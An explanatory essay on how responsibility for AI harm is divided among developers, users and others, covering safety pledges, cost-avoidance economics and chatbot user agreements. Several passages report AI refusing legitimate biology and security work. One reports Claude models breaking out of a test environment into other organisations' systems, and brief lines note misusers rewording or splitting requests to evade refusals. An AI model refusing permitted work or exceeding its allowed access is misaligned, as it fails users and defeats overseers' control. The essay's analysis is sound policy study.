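The comparison with Safety First is weakest for deliberate misuse. Eastman objected to blaming workers largely because they had little say over the hazards that injured them. Joseph Karlick was doing his job when a set screw caught his coat. A person who uses AI to clone a stranger's voice and demand a ransom has no such excuse. He creates the hazard by choice, picks the victim, and keeps the money while someone else suffers.

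### Carelessness and intent

Intent also affects which controls work. A careless worker doesn't want the accident, so a cover over the screw helps him. A fraudster tries to get around safeguards. If a chatbot refuses his request, he can reword it, split it into innocent-looking parts or switch to a model without safeguards. Engineering controls therefore lose some of their usual advantage. Threats of punishment become more useful, because someone planning a fraud can weigh the chance of prison in a way that a tired worker about to slip cannot.

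Deliberate misuse also accounts for much of the recorded harm. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) put malicious use at over 22 per cent of the harms in a public database of AI incidents, compared with 2 per cent for overreliance and loss of human agency. The real gap is probably smaller, since fraud is easier to notice and report than a user's gradual loss of the habit of checking answers.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that government restrictions on what AI companies may release are unfair. The restrictions burden companies that did not directly cause the harm, and the public loses a useful tool because a few people would abuse it. This is a good argument about who is to blame for the harm, but not about who has a duty to prevent it, since a bank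 should lock its vault even though a robber is wholly to blame for a robbery.

### What a model cannot learn from a request

Narayanan and Kapoor's better-known argument, from the 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, is about what developers can achieve. They argue that safety depends mostly on where and how someone uses a model, and that the model usually doesn't have this information.

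The main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click, as emails from honest companies do every day. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the fraudster never has to show the model, so a developer could reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails.

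They apply the same reasoning to disinformation and bioterrorism. Someone can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask about is ordinary synthetic biology. In 2024 they said that information on making pathogens was readily available online. In a later essay they conceded that AI may lower some information barriers, but maintained that the main obstacles are obtaining materials, equipment and practical skill.

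Human experts have trouble with missing context too. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity specialists helped sort requests into benign, ambiguous and high-risk groups. They had to discuss cases because the answer often depended on details the request left out, such as whether a system's owner had authorised the work. The final set of 150 includes 50 requests for which either limited help or a refusal would be reasonable.

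A developer could give the model more context, such as access to the user's personal information. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which restates the argument, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this would help a model judge intent, but object that it would also give thieves a new way to steal personal data.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the purpose, so a model should refuse to make them. The essay originally also listed sexual images made without the subject's consent, but they withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the subject consented. Many developers nevertheless have their models refuse to make any nude images, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile trade. Users lose much less from a ban on nudity than they would from a ban on emails.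 A safeguard at the model level can therefore make sense even when the model lacks context, but it will block some innocent requests, and the developer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

The published reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or where the model is used, so blanket statements do not help. Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025), in *Protecting society from AI misuse*, similarly defend targeted restrictions on certain capabilities, including limits on who may use some models. The two sides partly agree, since Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that training models to refuse harmful requests has reduced harmful output and can deter casual wrongdoers.

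A company that runs a model on its own servers also has information the model lacks, because it can review an account's whole history, which may contain hundreds of requests, instead of judging each one alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes it easier to detect misuse afterwards than to prevent it at the time. They would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Under their argument, developers would therefore still have a duty, though a different one.

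### Defences further downstream

Safety engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where people use it, such as a self-driving car on a particular kind of road. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety, in contrast to the "upstream" safety of a general model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the primary defences against misuse belong downstream, at the points where an attacker tries to do damage with the model's output.

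The defences against phishing include email scanners, browsers that block malicious sites and operating systems that prevent unauthorised access. The defences against biological attacks include checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Social media companies can counter disinformation by detecting and labelling automated accounts.

The duty falls on email providers, browser makers, DNA suppliers and public agencies, most of which have nothing to do with the person who typed the request, so this is different from blaming users. Most of the measures are also engineering controls. An email scanner protects a distracted reader much as a cover over a set screw protects a distracted worker. On the two men's list for phishing, only security training relies on people being careful.

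Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that downstream defences impose "a great cost on the rest of society". They argue that developers, who profit from the good uses of AI, have a moral obligation to bear some of the cost of the harmful ones, but add that the law has no way to make them do so.

The downstream approach is weak because it may give the duty to people who cannot carry it out. Large email providers have spent decades improving their filters, but schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are often poorly defended against cyberattacks, as the two men admit. They explain that governments neglect such defences because building them requires many agencies and firms to cooperate and legislators to provide money, whereas restricting a few AI companies takes only one decision. If nobody pays for the downstream defences, assigning the duty there does not reduce the hazard.

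### What tighter design costs everyone else

Safeguards can also block people who are trying to prevent harm. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, described its response to a cyberattack in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that the attack was fully autonomous. To analyse the attack, staff had to submit large numbers of real attack commands to an AI model. They first tried leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." The company then ran a downloadable model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers.

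Hugging Face distributes open models, so it has an interest in drawing attention to such failures. Developers may also not have chosen these restrictions freely. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the Trump administration made American companies limit their models' cybersecurity capabilities as a condition of release.

Biologists face similar refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. One legitimate task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. One hazardous task asked for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached file revealed that it was a toxin.

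The systems refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the legitimate tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones, depending on the combination. Nearly every combination refused legitimate work more often than hazardous work. Most refusals came from filters that blocked the request before the model could examine the data, and these filters seemed to respond to words such as "pathogen". The researchers work at biotech companies, which would benefit from fewer refusals, and they do not think an ideal system would accept all the legitimate tasks. But a filter that blocks antivenom research and misses a toxin in a file prevents useful work without adding much safety.

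Some refusals have little to do with dangerous knowledge. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether models would help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Even when the answer required no information that was dangerous in itself, the models helped in only 40.4 per cent of cases.

Developers can reduce mistaken refusals by checking who is asking, but this reduces users' privacy. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for security flaws in the engineer's own product. Claude Code found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. To apply for an exemption, the engineer would have had to wait several business days, hand over an identity document and give up any special limits on how long Anthropic kept the data. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz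 bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) notes that Anthropic's usage policy expressly allows people to test systems they own, so in this one case the safeguard blocked work that the company's own rules permitted.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) proposes giving defenders wide access to the most capable models and relying on monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He argues that skilled attackers will avoid monitored services, and that downloadable models are only a few months behind the most capable ones. His proposal would reduce refusals but require the company to monitor its customers. Someone who objects to both refusals and monitoring has to accept more misuse or find another party to prevent it.

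These drawbacks are a reason to design safeguards carefully, and sometimes to leave them out. They do not show that users should be responsible for harms that an accurate safeguard with few drawbacks would have prevented.

### Four people and one word

*Foreseeable misuse* is misuse that a maker could reasonably expect and might therefore have to design for. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) explains that the harms a maker should foresee depend on a product's likely uses, giving the example of a bicycle helmet, which should protect the head in an accident. The manufacturer knows that some customers will crash, but not which ones or whether the crash will be their own fault.

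Someone can foresee a harm without being able to prevent it. An AI developer, for example, can be certain that somebody will use its model for phishing and still be unable to tell which emails are fraudulent. The ordinary idea of foreseeability, rather than the tests courts use, is enough to compare four people who appear in arguments about AI harm.

A user who sets out to commit a crime with an AI system knows what he intends and can prevent the harm by not acting. The developer can foresee the general kind of crime and make some versions of it harder to commit. How much it should do depends partly on how good its safeguards already are. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that when a user deliberately bypasses a robust safeguard, the act may be unforeseeable and fall outside the developer's responsibility. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would allow that excuse only for sophisticated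 attacks, because otherwise a developer could build weak safeguards and then blame whoever broke them.

The person who trusts a wrong answer has usually asked an ordinary question and intends no harm. The developer is better placed to foresee the error because it can test a model on thousands of questions before release. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude overreliance on bad legal or medical advice from their argument, and say it makes sense to study models to understand that overreliance.

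How easily a user could prevent the harm depends on who the user is. A lawyer can look up a case before citing it in court. A patient who asks about a symptom because they don't know what it means may have no way to check the answer. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that people stop being suspicious because the answers are nearly accurate. Another expert says deployers may have reasons not to use methods that would reduce overreliance. A hospital that buys a medical chatbot, for example, can decide whether a doctor reviews its advice.

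A person in distress may be unable to judge the danger. A company that offers a sympathetic chatbot to the public can expect some of its users to be lonely, very young or suicidal. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Malicious use was prominent, but in 146 incidents the main failure was overreliance or a misleadingly human-like design, and 49 of those involved psychological harm.

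The argument about missing context is much weaker for a user in crisis than for the fraudster. A phishing email looks like any other email, whereas someone in crisis may tell the chatbot about it. Some people hide their distress or present it as fiction, and relatives and doctors may be able to help in ways a company cannot. But the company can change how the chatbot responds to signs of distress, and the user may be unable to follow a warning.

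**The third party who never used the system** has accepted no agreement, seen no disclaimer, and can take only general precautions against crimes that others plan. Even so, people sometimes blame the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault in invented cases. In one, a criminal cloned a woman's voice from her TikTok videos, faked a kidnapping and deceived her husband, who did not verify the story.

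Across the four cases in the study, 36 per cent of participants assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 71 of 97 responses, at least part of the system's share went to the user or the victim instead of the company that deployed it. Some of that was arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for this, blame still shifted towards the user or victim in 26 of 95 responses.

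Critics of AI companies reply that the word "misuse" is applied to all four people. A company can forbid fraud, reliance on medical advice and unsupervised use by children in the same document, and later call any of them a breach of its rules. The third party has broken no rule, but is also told that the harm happened because somebody misused the product. In the Raine case, OpenAI alleged misuse by a suicidal teenager, a word that people also use for criminals' behavior.

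The reply is correct about the word. A frightened teenager does not deserve the same blame as a fraudster just because both broke a rule, but this does not weaken the case for holding the fraudster responsible. Developers also do not always emphasise misuse. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* found that malicious use made up only 4 per cent of the risks that developers listed in their model documentation, and overreliance 0.6 per cent. Both figures are far below the corresponding shares of recorded harm, which suggests that developers failed to plan for harms they could have foreseen.

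Developers may also put responsibility on users without intending to deceive anyone. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an interview study, found that developers felt they had done what they could and that it was then up to the user to stay safe. They held this view even when committed to preventing harm.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Several people could often prevent the same harm, so the law needs a way to decide which of them should be responsible for doing so. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed one in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. He wanted accident law to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. He therefore argued that the law should place responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972)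 applies the idea to pollution as well as accidents. The party that pays need not be at fault, as under workers' compensation.

The following invented figures illustrate the method. Suppose that an AI service leads to 1,000 harms, each costing $50,000, for a total of $50 million. The net gain from a safety measure is the value of the harms it prevents minus its cost. In the first case, careless users cause most of the harms. In the second, determined wrongdoers cause 900 of them. The filter still stops 60 per cent of the other 100 harms, but only 10 per cent of the wrongdoers' 900. Enforcement, meaning investigation and punishment, deters 20 per cent of the wrongdoers.

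| Source of most harms | Measure | Cost | Harms prevented | Value of harms prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless users | Filter that stops 60% | $5m | 600 | $30m | $25m |
| Careless users | Warning that stops 5% | $0.1m | 50 | $2.5m | $2.4m |
| Determined wrongdoers | Same filter | $5m | 150 | $7.5m | $2.5m |
| Determined wrongdoers | Enforcement | $3m | 180 | $9m | $6m |

When most users are careless, the developer should build the filter. The warning leaves 950 of the 1,000 harms in place, even though it saves $25 for every dollar spent and the filter saves only $6. When most users are determined wrongdoers, enforcement gains more than the filter, so the first duty should move from the developer to whoever can catch and punish them, such as the police or a host that can close their accounts, and not to ordinary users.

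Even if enforcement comes first and deters 180 harms, the developer may still have reason to add the filter, which would stop 132 of the remaining 820. Preventing those harms is worth $6.6 million, so adding the filter would still gain $1.6 million. If mistaken refusals cost legitimate users more than that, the filter is no longer worth adding. In the first situation, where the filter gained $25 million, refusals would have to cost over fifteen times as much to cancel the benefit.

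Real figures of this kind are hard to obtain. In *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner (2005) criticised Calabresi for reaching conclusions without studying how the law worked in practice. He gives the example of Calabresi's claim, made without citing data, that workers' compensation had made an "enormous" difference to workplace accidents. Posner thought the effect was unclear, and that compensation might even have increased injuries by making workers less careful. Similarly, making AI developers pay would not necessarily make their products safer.

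*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic analyses tend to find developers the least-cost avoiders, which gives some support for assigning responsibility to them first. But who should be responsible can differ from one risk to another. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) argues that when a car park uses AI to read number plates, the operator, as deployer, should guard against drivers who enter with fake ones.

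Calabresi and Melamed also argue that when nobody knows who could avoid a harm most cheaply, the cost should go to the party that can most easily get whoever that is to act. A developer that hosts its own model can change its prices, demand identification or close an account. The victim of a voice-cloning crime cannot bargain with a criminal he has never met. This uncertainty is therefore a reason to put more of the cost on the developer, even for deliberate misuse.

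Assigning responsibility by cost alone can also produce a result that many people would find unfair. The husband in the fake kidnapping might have exposed the fraud by telephoning his wife, which is cheaper than any filter. A rule based only on cost could therefore leave him with the whole loss. Calabresi and Melamed recognise the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice, as well as efficiency, as grounds for such decisions. For reasons of distribution or justice, a society could make the criminal pay, or the company if the criminal cannot be found, even when the victim could have prevented the harm cheaply.

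## What safety pledges and user agreements ask of each side

AI developers promise governments and the public in their safety pledges that they will do nearly all the work of preventing harm, but in their user agreements they make each customer responsible for what the system produces.

### What developers promise

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's published text of the commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, states in its introduction that companies have "a duty to make sure their products are safe" before releasing them. It explains that this means testing the systems, letting outsiders test them, assessing their risks and publishing the results. A company could do all of that and still release an unsafe product, because none of the eight commitments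 is a promise to hold back a model that does badly in tests.

Half of the commitments concern testing and disclosure. The companies promised *red-teaming*, in which experts attack a model to find out what harm it can do, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to share information about dangers and to publish each major new model's abilities and limits. Two other commitments, closer to engineering controls, are to protect unreleased *model weights*, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of the model, from theft and to develop watermarks or similar marks that identify AI-made images and sound. The last two are to study risks to society and to use AI on problems such as cancer. Commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of July 2023.

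None of the eight commitments requires anything of users. The companies agreed to red-team for misuse and to support research on making systems more robust against it, so in this text misuse is a hazard for the developer to plan for. They also agreed to publish each model's "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". This list helps people choose the right tool, but a company could later cite it against someone who uses the wrong one.

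The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies from several continents made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further on design. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to publish a framework explaining how it would stay below them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below its thresholds. Not building or releasing the system is elimination, the top of the hierarchy of controls, although each company sets its own thresholds. The signatories also agreed to consider how well their safeguards reduce the risks of "foreseeable use and misuse", which makes foreseeable misuse part of the developer's job.

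American developers made their latest joint pledge to the Trump administration on 29 September 2026. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
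- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not break into technical systems in unintended ways. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed such incidents. Anthropic, for example, reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. None of those cases involved misuse by a user, so responsibility fell on the developer alone.

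The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December the companies accepted deadlines. They are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

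Trump obtained a text the companies signed about their own conduct, but his remarks at the signing were about catching criminals. He told reporters that people would use frontier models for good and that when they did not, "we are going to nab them". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies for the job. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which deals with how companies treat consumers.

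Two other recent texts are vaguer. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, which promises shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth. The Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December, after talks King Charles began with AI leaders in September. It is unclear even whether the companies signed them. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that calls the companies signatories, but the organiser's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026), mentions only participants who contributed.

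One of the ten principles is that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", which is a duty for designers. Another, as The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) paraphrases it, keeps humans responsible for the most consequential decisions. This principle puts responsibility on developers if those humans are the executives who decide to release a model, but it could produce the moral crumple zone that Elish described if they are the doctor or clerk who approves the model's recommendation. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, responded to the principles by calling for clarity about who is accountable at each stage, from design to decommissioning.

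### A company's own list

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which the company updated in July 2026, is more detailed than any joint pledge. It lists what Anthropic does to meet its commitments. Before a release, the company tests models for dangerous abilities and has worked with outside evaluators, including British and American government institutes. With each new model family, it publishes a *system card*, a report on the models' abilities, limits and test results.

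The page also describes changes to the product. Claude does not generate images or video of people, so it cannot make sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. Removing a capability is more reliable than a rule against using it. Separate programs called classifiers also scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

Anthropic also says its usage policy is meant to "help our users stay safe", and lists account restrictions and bans among the ways it enforces the policy. Users must be 18 or older. When the company sees signs that a user may be younger, it disables the account until the person proves their age through an outside verification firm. Critics of AI developers would have a weaker case if most rules were backed by a safeguard like this.

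The page's lists on risk assessment and child safety both begin with the statement that Anthropic "may employ" the techniques that follow, so readers cannot tell from these lists which techniques the company applied to a particular model.

| Pledge | Design | Testing | Disclosure | User conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Protect model weights; mark AI-made images and sound | Internal and external red-teaming; rewards for finding flaws | Reports on abilities, limits and suitable uses | None |
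| Seoul, 2024 | Stop if risks stay above the company's threshold | Assess risks before release | Publish a safety framework | None |
| White House accord, 2026 | Internal controls on models | Internal checks; outside auditor | Reports to independent directors | None |
| Anthropic's page, 2026 | Classifiers; no images of people | Tests by staff and outsiders | System cards and risk reports | Usage policy; minimum age |

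All four texts put the main duty on the developer. They are stronger on finding and reporting hazards than on removing them. Of the three joint texts in the table, only Seoul includes a clear promise to stop.

### Whether companies keep their pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies that had made the 2023 commitments, including those that joined after July. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

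A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company could be guarding its weights carefully and still score zero. It may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security, but outsiders cannot rely on a promise they cannot check. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that warns of catastrophic risk from AI, published another assessment in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

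The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds. The institute has long called for strong action against AI risk and several of its reviewers share its concerns, so less worried reviewers might have given higher grades. The finding about pausing depends less on their outlook, because anyone can compare successive versions of a company's published policy. Commitments to pause were also the most important kind of promise in the Seoul text. Anthropic says only that it revised its policy in February 2026 to reflect its current understanding of AI and how to reduce catastrophic risk.

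Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models for download. It told Axios that its business customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can add the controls they need. This is true of downloadable models, and it moves much of the duty from the developer to the deployer. The people who use the deployer's product still cannot add the controls themselves.

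A company can also fail to keep its testing promises without changing its published policy. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the intrusion at Hugging Face, and that the company ignored them. In company emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The critics' argument has mostly lacked such evidence from internal records. However, this evidence suggests that OpenAI neglected a hazard, not that it did so because it could blame users.

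### Turning promises into law

California and New York have made some of these promises compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

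SB 53 makes it harder for a company to abandon a promise quietly. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it may not make materially misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. But the company writes the framework, so it can lower the standard as long as it explains why. Anthropic now keeps both a compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations and its older scaling policy, which remains voluntary and sometimes goes further than the law. If Anthropic weakened a promise that appears only in the scaling policy, SB 53's rules on frameworks might not apply.

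New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a similar revenue threshold. It also requires developers to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have regulated the product itself, by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act closer to California's.

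Both laws leave out most harms that ordinary users encounter. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Wrong medical advice that a chatbot gives to thousands of people, one at a time, does not meet that definition, nor does a voice-cloning fraud against one family. Only the attorney general can seek the fines, so an injured user cannot use the law to claim compensation. Duball notes that states are addressing chatbots and automated decisions through other, narrower laws.

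### What the chatbot contracts require

User agreements cover smaller harms as well as large ones. *Terms of (Ab)Use*, the most detailed study of these agreements, examines the consumer terms of six services as a customer in the European Union would encounter them. Two of the services are from large technology companies (Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot), two are from newer American companies (ChatGPT and Claude), and two are from elsewhere (Mistral's Le Chat and China's DeepSeek).

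The researchers saved the documents on 6 November 2025. There were 21 because most of the companies spread their terms over several pages. The researchers then asked 59 questions about each service's terms, covering what the company promised, what it prohibited and who was liable for what. Four annotators worked in six different pairs, one for each service, and the two members of each pair answered every question separately. In 86 cases, one annotator had missed something or the two had recorded different answers. A colleague with experience of legal terms reread the text with them to settle each case.

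| What the terms contain | Services out of six |
|---|---|
| User responsible and liable for inputs | 6 |
| User responsible and liable for outputs | 6 |
| Company accepts liability for inputs or outputs | 0 |
| Guidance on how to meet these responsibilities | 0 |
| Breach can lead to suspension or termination | 6 |
| Ban on jailbreaking and reverse engineering | 5 |
| Company promises accuracy, performance or stability | 0 |
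| Company uses automated filters | 6 |
| Explanation of how the filters work | 0 |

Making users responsible for inputs is mostly reasonable, since they decide what to type. Making them responsible for outputs is harder to justify, because outputs also depend on the model and on the *system prompt*, instructions that the company adds to the user's request, usually without showing the user. The user can change only the request. Knowing in advance what a model might produce would require examining how it works, which five of the six companies forbid. The researchers conclude that users cannot fulfil some of their duties without breaking the terms.

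All six agreements also make users responsible for the output, including when a third party complains about it, whether or not the user chose to do something wrong. The two cases deserve separate treatment. A user who asks for a story about a neighbour and publishes it as fact has chosen to spread a falsehood and can fairly be held responsible. But a user can also ask an innocent question and receive a passage copied from a novel, without having chosen to copy anything.

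The chatbot terms are very broad, like the Great Western's rule against exposing oneself to danger. They list what users must not do, but none defines permitted uses or describes what the service is designed for. None explains which breaches lead to suspension and which to termination. A user who wants to stay within the rules has to guess what a filter will allow.

One of Mistral's clauses goes further than the others by forbidding the customer to report a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law requires it. Safety First, by contrast, encouraged workers to report hazards such as loose nails. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide or deploy AI systems to report serious incidents, but Mistral's clause does not distinguish business customers from consumers, so a private user could read it as an order not to report incidents.

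The researchers accept that warranty disclaimers are probably common across online services. They cite an earlier analysis of 13 AI providers by Lilian Edwards and colleagues, which found that the terms unconditionally assigned users the risk of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content. Edwards and colleagues concluded that AI companies were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, like websites that host other people's posts. The comparison is a poor fit because an AI company's model produces the text or image that causes the trouble, whereas a website only hosts what other people made.

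The study has three main limits. The researchers counted only documents that formed part of the contract, which excluded help pages and model reports. Anthropic, for instance, publishes prompting guides and a help centre on its safeguards, which may contain useful advice that the company has not promised in the contract to provide. Three of the six services have also revised their terms or policies since the study, though a preliminary check suggested that many of the problems remained. Finally, the researchers studied what companies wrote, not how often they suspend accounts or pursue users for losses.

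The researchers argue that several of these terms are potentially unfair under EU consumer law, and a court could refuse to enforce them. But until someone challenges such a term, a user who reads it has good reason to believe it is binding.

### When the tool acts for the user

Contracts for AI programming tools follow the same pattern, even though these tools now do much more than suggest a line of code. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 documents from nine providers, including GitHub, Cursor and Replit. Two researchers independently coded each document's terms on ownership, liability, data and use.

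The providers generally give users rights in the output and make them responsible for checking it. OpenAI's users own what the system produces but "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness". GitHub makes users fully responsible for its assistant's suggestions, including whether they infringe someone's copyright. Anthropic's consumer terms state in capital letters that people use the service "solely at your own risk", and limit the company's total liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the customer has paid.

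Some providers also require users to give an *indemnity*, a promise to cover another party's losses or legal costs. Replit's users must cover any loss the company suffers because of how they use the platform. JetBrains requires users to defend it against claims about their inputs and outputs. Unlike a checking clause, which gives users a duty, an indemnity makes them pay, possibly for the company's lawyers as well.

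Programmers are better placed than most people to accept the first of these. They can read code, run tests and reject a bad suggestion, and many employers already require a second person to review changes. The duty is much more demanding when the tool is an *agent*, which plans a task and carries it out with little supervision. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to update a shop's payment page and finds the next morning that it has changed forty files. Treude finds that the contracts treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intentions, however independently it acted, so the programmer is responsible for every change, including any that nobody asked for.

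Anthropic's terms explicitly cover "Actions", such as operating software, so the company foresaw that its products would act on a user's behalf. Treude considers the usual allocation of responsibility coherent when a person closely supervises an assistant, but leaves open whether it suits more independent agents. Treude's analysis of nine providers is preliminary, but its findings agree with those of *Terms of (Ab)Use*, which covers a largely different set of products. Treude also found that programming tools rarely show developers the obligations they have accepted, so a programmer may see them only once, when creating an account.

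### Where developers agree to pay

Developers do accept some of the cost for business customers. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims over the output, and to pay any resulting damages. OpenAI offers businesses a comparable indemnity. Replit, by contrast, requires its users to promise to protect the company.

This arrangement makes sense because the developer chose the training data, and a customer has no practical way to tell whether a paragraph or a block of code closely copies something in it. The developer can filter the data or check outputs for copied passages, so it can probably prevent this kind of harm at the lowest cost. It can also spread the cost of occasional lawsuits over all its customers.

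The exclusions are substantial. Treude reports that OpenAI's indemnity does not protect a customer who "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features. It also does not cover products still in testing. Microsoft also required customers to use the filters built into its products. These conditions make some sense, because a developer should not have to insure someone who switches off the safeguard. They resemble the exception for wilful misconduct in workers' compensation, though "ignored" could also describe a customer who was careless.

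People with ordinary consumer accounts get no such protection, although they know even less about the training data than a company with its own lawyers. This may be partly because they rarely face copyright suits. Business customers also pay more and can refuse to sign. The indemnities show that developers can accept liability for output when a customer has enough bargaining power to ask for it. But the indemnities cover only copyright and similar claims, not claims from people injured by a wrong answer.

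### Where the shift happens

A company can be sincere in both its safety pledges and its user agreements. It may test whether a model would be useful to terrorists and also forbid terrorists to use it. Whether responsibility shifts to the user depends on which harms the pledges cover.

The developer has extensive duties to prevent its model from helping someone make a biological weapon. It has promised to test for the danger and may have built classifiers to block such help, and two states require or will soon require it to publish a plan. The user agreement adds a prohibition for the user without removing any of these duties. When a model breaks into other people's computers during a test, no user is involved, and the 2026 accord makes the developer responsible for preventing this.

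A patient might ask a chatbot for a safe dose of a medicine and get a number ten times too high. Under the 2023 commitments, the developer should have published the model's significant limitations. The Seoul promise to stop covers severe risks, and SB 53 covers catastrophes. The 2026 accord adds auditors, but they assess the company's own controls, and the reported terms don't mention medical errors. The user agreement, by contrast, applies directly to this error. It disclaims accuracy, makes the patient responsible for the output and, in ChatGPT's case, requires the patient to evaluate it.

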